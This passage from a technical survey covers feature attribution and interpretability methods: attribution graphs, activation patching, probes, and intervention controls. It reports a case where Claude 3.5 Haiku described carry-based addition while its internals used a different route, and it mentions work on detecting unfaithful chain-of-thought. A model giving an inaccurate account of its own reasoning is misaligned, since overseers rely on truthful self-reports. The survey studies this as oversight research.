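The main reply is that the theorem describes a worst case. It shows that a score can fail to support an inference about local behavior, not that scores always fail, and training doesn't select for models that mislead analysts. In Nguyen's deletion tests, integrated gradients beat random deletion orders on most tokens, so its scores contained some information about that model.

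Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, attribute the result to its very general assumptions. They show that for a smooth model, any method with completeness, linearity and the zero rule gives each feature a score equal to its slope times its distance from the reference, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the remainder. If the model is nearly linear, a large score indicates a steep slope. This inference can fail when the model curves between the reference and the input, as both loan functions do. Taimeskhanov and Garreau would keep only linearity, because they find completeness and the zero rule too restrictive.

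Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, also find that the value of an explanation depends on what one already knows about the model. They start with all the models that would make the observed prediction. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one of them, and informative if the models that remain form a less complex set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its models can fit random labels.

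A small decision tree's output is a series of flat steps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at an input rules out only the trees with a step exactly there, and the remaining set is just as complex as before. For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient together determine the entire function. They no longer do if the model might have tiny, steep wiggles, because the gradient could then describe a wiggle instead of the overall trend.

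They prove that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. A developer can also make a gradient explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. Their proofs are for tabular data, and an explanation counts as informative only if it narrows down the model's behavior as a whole. Someone who only wants to know what happens without the guarantor needs much less than that.

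To find out whether removing a sentence from the prompt would change the model's answer, a person can delete it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. They find that this can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. For questions about a range of inputs, the analyst can test a random sample. If at least 1% of the relevant variations would reverse the decision, 459 random variations have at least a 99% chance of including one that does. That many runs take little compute for a small classifier but can require a lot for a large language model with a long prompt. The analyst also has to decide which variations are relevant, which is harder for a paragraph of text than for a number such as income.

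*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### The same function by different steps

So far, the failures are about behavior, and enough well-chosen runs could fix them. More runs don't help when two models have identical behavior but compute it differently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* contains a small example. Writing $[z]_+$ for $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the two networks are

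$$\text{Network 1: } \big[\,[x_1]_+ - 1 - [x_2]_+\,\big]_+ \qquad\qquad \text{Network 2: } \big[\,[x_1 - 1]_+ - [x_2]_+\,\big]_+$$

Network 1 subtracts 1 in its second stage. Network 2 subtracts it in the first stage and replaces any negative result with zero. If $x_1$ is at least 1, these differences do not affect the output. If $x_1$ is below 1, both networks output 0. They therefore agree on every input, and no test based only on inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

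At the input $(3,1)$, both networks output 1. With $(0,0)$ as the reference, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5 for both networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed the method so that two networks with the same output for every input always get the same scores, a property they call implementation invariance. They argue that training can produce either network by chance, depending on the initial weights, and that credit for the output shouldn't depend on such accidents. Later work has kept this requirement. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that attributions should ignore every aspect of the implementation, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its own method has the property.

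This is a sensible requirement for explaining behavior, but it means that the scores can't be used to distinguish mechanisms that produce the same behavior. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME have the same limitation because they use only the model's outputs. Measuring interactions between features doesn't necessarily help. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) extends integrated gradients to pairs of features and keeps implementation invariance, so its scores would also be identical for the two networks.

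Scores from layer-wise relevance propagation do depend on the implementation. Its basic rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for Network 1, but 2 and −1 for Network 2. However, these scores don't identify the steps either, because a network that computed $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1 - x_2$ would also get 2 and −1 at this input.

In a language model, the path that integrated gradients follows passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any text. Two models that give the same output for every prompt could behave differently at those points, and so could get different scores. The scores would then reflect a real difference between the models, but only in how they respond to inputs they never receive in use.

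### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a case where a model's stated method differed from the one they traced inside it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it replied "95". When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

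The researchers' attribution graph showed two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the sum. Components that responded to numbers near 36 and near 60 fed into a component for sums near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. Components for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed into one that worked like an entry in a memorized addition table, and this fed into a component for sums ending in 5.

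Together the two paths are enough to determine the answer, since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. In both the stated method and the traced one, the 5 comes from 6 + 9. The 9 in the tens place comes from 3 + 5 + 1 in the stated method, but from the rough estimate in the traced one.

Importance scores for the digits can't settle this disagreement. Suppose the target is the sum itself and the reference for each digit is zero. The scores for the digits 3, 6, 5 and 9 are then 30, 6, 50 and 9, which add up to 95. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give these scores, because the digits don't interact in the sum. Any correct method of addition would produce the same scores. With a language model, the target would more likely be the log-probability of "95". High scores for all four digits would still fit both accounts, because changing any one digit makes 95 the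 wrong answer.

Testing more sums wouldn't help if the model always got them right. Even a perfect record on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would be consistent with both methods. Mistakes would be more useful, because two methods that make different mistakes no longer compute the same function and can be distinguished by their answers. Forgetting to carry makes the answer 10 too low, and only when the ones digits add up to 10 or more. A bad estimate of the sum could make the answer 10 too high or 10 too low, whether or not there is anything to carry.

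The traced account needs its own evidence, since the graph describes a simplified replacement for the model. Lindsey and colleagues treat such graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing the original model's internal activity. In one test, the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number and the journal's founding date imply 1995, and the component for 6 + 9 was active even though the text contained no addition problem. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the component helps determine the last digit. But the published examples are selected successes, and the researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

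The model may have misdescribed its method because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. The method it described is also a correct way to get 95, so checking the explanation's arithmetic wouldn't have exposed the problem.

### More than one account can fit the internals

Access to a model's internals allows many more tests, but it doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many parts of this network could each reproduce its output perfectly without the rest. For each part, several sequences of logic gates matched the neurons' activity.

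Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons affected the network's output in the same way as changing the corresponding step affected the algorithm's. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network. The researchers discuss two possible responses, accepting any account that predicts and controls the network or adding stricter criteria.

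Some of these alternatives may be less different than they look. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept the task fixed but varied how common the words in the prompts were. Standard methods identified different sets of components that carried out the same computation. Finding different components is therefore not enough to show that a model performs a different computation.

Claims about a model's internals still need to be tested against its behavior. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods alone are too fragile to show whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. They cite a classifier that seemed to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. It had learned from affirmative statements and failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of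 truth. The same caution seems reasonable for simpler claims. An analyst who claims that a component adds last digits should check its effect across many sums and contexts, including ones where the claim predicts no effect.

### What scores for an answer can still do

Scores can't identify the mechanism, but they can count against some hypotheses about it. If a model solves the pens problem by multiplying 3 by 4, changing "4" to "6" should change its answer. If it keeps answering "7", the hypothesis is wrong, at least for those prompts. A strong effect of the 6 and the 9 on Claude's answer would count against the idea that it had only estimated the sum from the tens digits.

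A low score alone is weaker evidence than a direct test, because a model may use a sentence whose leave-one-out score is zero, as in the "either is enough" rule. Even direct tests cannot distinguish between hypotheses that make the same predictions.

Scores can also show where to look for a problem. When Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied integrated gradients to a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, they found that the model associated the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions. This finding is about the model's behavior, and an analyst could confirm it by substituting other names.

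The researchers had a more surprising result with a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms, which should have affected their contributions. The scores didn't explain why, so the researchers examined the network's architecture and found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond had to contribute equally, whatever they were bonded to.

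## Testing a claim about the computation inside the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have memorized a link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" that doesn't involve Texas. Both routes depend on "Dallas" and "capital", so scores over the prompt could be high for those words in either case. "Texas" can't get a score because it isn't in the prompt.

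Deciding between the two routes takes an experiment inside the model:

1. State the intermediate step and a rival explanation. Here, the hypothesis is that Claude represents Texas and uses it to choose the capital, and the rival is the memorized link.
2. Find something inside the model that represents the step.
3. Predict what changing it will do. If Claude uses Texas, replacing it with California should produce "Sacramento". If Claude relies only on the memorized link, the answer should stay "Austin".
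4. Make the change and run the rest of the model.
5. Make similar changes that should not produce the predicted answer, as controls.

A graph alone, like the one Tan and colleagues built for "First" and "«", gets only as far as step 2.

### Building the graph

Single neurons are hard to label because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, for the layers that process each token position separately. Its artificial neurons, called features, often respond to a recognizable concept. In this section, "feature" means one of these neurons, not a part of the prompt. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

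The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, and the direct effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

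Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection from $s$ to $t$. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature's input. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a program removes the parts of the graph with little influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of features and other nodes about tenfold and lose about 20% of the explained behavior. The researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and manually group features with similar roles.

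In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut exists alongside the two-step route.

### From Austin to Sacramento

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing each group of features in Claude itself, setting the group to a negative multiple of its original activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "Austin" features but hardly affected the group that promotes naming a capital, and Claude answered with other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the capital-naming group and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

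Part of this agreement is nearly automatic. With attention held fixed, suppressing a feature almost has to weaken the features it feeds directly, because the experiment uses the same connections as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is whether the change reaches more distant features and the answer.

Replacing the Texas features with California ones is a stronger test than only suppressing them, because a damaged model can go wrong in many ways, but the replacement should make it name California's capital. To find the California features, the researchers built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

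This result is hard to explain if Claude relies only on the shortcut, because "Dallas" was still in the prompt. It doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate California. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the answer came from the original model, which makes the test partly independent of the substitute. If the substitute were misleading, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear.

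### Activation patching

In activation patching, an analyst runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and lets the model finish. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) did this in *MicroLens* with Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. Their prompt asked for the capital of Russia, and they replaced the vector at "Russia" with the corresponding vector from the same prompt about Japan. Replacing it at layers up to 21 changed the answer to "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow", because later positions already contained the information about Russia.

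Patching therefore adds to the graph's account where and when the computation happens. It needs no substitute model, and it copies a vector that the model itself produced. But that vector contains everything the model had computed at that position. Copying the vector for "Oakland" over the one for "Dallas" would bring in the city as well as the state, so the model could get "Sacramento" from either one.

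To change only the state, Zahedi and colleagues use a narrower edit. If $d_T$ and $d_C$ are directions of length 1 that represent Texas and California, the vector $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_T)\, d_T + s\,|h \cdot d_T|\, d_C$$

where $s$ sets the strength. If $h$ has a component of 3 along the Texas direction and $s$ is 4, the edit removes the 3 and adds 12 along the California direction. Applied to "Dallas" at layer 21 with this strength, it changed Gemma's answer from "Austin", with a probability of 92%, to "Sacramento", with 89%.

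They also ran controls on questions about national capitals. Swapping one country for another in this way produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, while random edits of the same size never did. Copying the whole vector worked for 99%, which gives a realistic maximum for the narrower edit.

### Readable information and used information

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a model's activations. If a probe can predict from a vector that it refers to a city in Texas, the vector contains enough information to make that prediction, but the model may not use that information. The probe may even have learned that Dallas and Houston are in Texas, in which case the step from city to state happens in the probe and not in the model.

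Zahedi and colleagues found a case where the model did not use information they could read from its internal vectors. They used a lens, which translates a vector into the words it tends to make the model output. In questions about the capital of the state or country containing a city, they could read the state or country both at the city's name and at the last position, where the model produces its answer. Swapping in a different state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time. Edits at the last position showed that the model did not use the state or country there.

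Conversely, a failed edit is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept, because the analyst may have edited the wrong direction. When the task was to give a word's opposite, swaps along the lens's directions, at the standard strength, never worked. But copying the word's whole vector from another prompt changed the answer in 80% of cases, so the vector must have held what the model needed.

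*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs that explain a probe's output instead of the model's. The graphs vary from prompt to prompt but share a core of features. They help explain how the model builds the information that the probe reads, but only an intervention can show whether later layers use that information.

### Repeating the Dallas test

In a 2025 overview of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Claude, also has both a Texas step and shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, extended the test to 100 prompts, half about US states and half about countries. They used a language model to group the features, and 97 of the resulting graphs had a group for the intermediate place. The probability of the correct answer fell when they suppressed that group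 and rose when they doubled its activation.

Birardi and Paulo (2025) ran the largest test, in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They tried to change Gemma-2-2B's answer from each state's capital to every other state's capital, and ran similar swaps on three other kinds of question. As a control, they used the same number of random features from the same layers.

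| Question | Pairs | Redirected with labeled features | Redirected with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These results are better evidence that the labels are accurate than that the model takes two steps. A swap could change the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination, and the researchers counted the best combination at the best strength they found. Amplifying features that promote "Sacramento" should make the model say "Sacramento" however it normally computes the answer. A test of the intermediate step would have to count only swaps that change the state features alone.

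The controls also show why a drop in the original answer's probability is poor evidence. In three of the four domains, random features weakened the original answer more than the labeled ones, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. Controls can make a low success rate meaningful. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes inserting the activation pattern for a concept into Claude models and asking whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, but there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.

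### Limits of graphs and interventions

The substitute model may compute its answer differently from the original. On an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original for only about half of the test prompts. Error nodes hide this gap on the prompt under study, but it can reappear when something changes. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the two models and found that the models' internal responses were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged over further layers. The graphs were more accurate about the effects of individual features. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

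A transcoder can also fit a model less well after the model is edited. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model and kept the old transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the share of influence that passed from the prompt to the output through features, instead of starting at error nodes, fell by about 0.3. The share hardly changed on prompts about neighboring facts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that replacements built from a model's own most active neurons match its output probabilities better than transcoders do, so transcoders may not be the closest substitute.

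Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they don't show why the model moved information from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude which of three years World War II ended in. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but it didn't show how Claude determined that 1945 was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention to the graphs. For other prompts, error nodes cover most of the path. Partly because of problems like these, Lindsey and colleagues succeeded on only about one prompt in four.

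A graph's contents also depend on how much the analyst prunes. One graph in *Circuit Tracing* had 236 nodes at a lenient setting and 55 at the default. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes pruning the same graph at many settings and reporting the share of settings in which each edge survives. An edge that survives 24 of 25 settings is a safer basis for a claim than one that survives 3, though a stable edge can still misdescribe the original model.

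Interventions can push activations outside their normal range. Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so researchers use negative values or activate new features far more strongly than usual. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that these stronger interventions compensate for parts of the mechanism that the features miss. The model may then be responding to a state it never reaches in normal use. Birardi and Paulo amplified features 20 times by default, but their successful swaps clustered around 2.4 and 6.9 times. Too much amplification sometimes disrupted the text altogether.

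### Following a computation through written reasoning

An attribution graph normally explains one token, so a chain of thought with 500 tokens would need 500 graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) instead builds one graph per sentence, from a few tokens that the model was uncertain about and that strongly influence the sentence. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for components that carry out the same kind of inference at several points in a written deduction.

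Graphs of an existing text leave out what the model might have written instead. An ordinary backward pass can't include these alternatives, because choosing a token is a jump from one option to another and has no derivative. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem with a formula that could also be used to score internal components. Let $z$ be the strength of a component and $F$ a score for the finished text, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

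$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathbb{E}[F] = \mathbb{E}\Big[F \sum_t \frac{d}{dz} \ln P_z(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sampled responses. Every derivative on the right is of a probability, which changes smoothly. Suppose that a model solves the pens problem 90% of the time if it starts by multiplying and 10% of the time if it starts by adding. If strengthening a component makes multiplying 1 percentage point more likely and changes nothing else, accuracy rises by 0.8 points, and the formula gives this effect without a derivative of the choice itself. For long responses, the sum has thousands of noisy terms, so a reliable estimate may need a great many samples.

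The direct alternative is to change the component and see what the model writes. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, Claude wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Intervening on these planning features at other positions, as a control, had no effect. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also uses feature graphs to test for planning.

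Similar experiments could test whether written reasoning is needed. Zahedi and colleagues found that the correct answer was often the lens's top word before Gemma had written any reasoning. This was true for 89% to 92% of simple retrieval questions and 39% to 63% of questions with several steps, compared with at most 5% for wrong alternatives. But this early answer may have no effect on the final one. Researchers could check by swapping it for another answer before the reasoning starts and seeing whether the model's conclusion changes.

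### What a report should state

For importance scores, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of the assumptions behind the numbers. Their survey leaves out research on internal mechanisms, where a reader needs further details to judge a claim:

- The proposed intermediate step, the rival explanation, and the result that each one predicts.
- The model, the prompts and the target, along with how many prompts the researchers tried and how many gave no usable graph.
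- How they found the internal representation, and whether they fixed its label before seeing the results of the intervention, as Lindsey and colleagues did.
- The pruning settings, and how much of the influence in the graph comes from error nodes.
- The layers, positions and strength of the change, and whether attention could respond to it. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, so a reader also needs to know how wide the search was.
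- The results for random changes of the same size, after an equally wide search for the best settings.
- The predictions that failed, including cases where the old answer disappeared but the predicted one didn't replace it.
- The range of prompts that the claim covers. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph to a record of one run of a program, so a claim about how a model finds state capitals in general needs tests on many states and many wordings.
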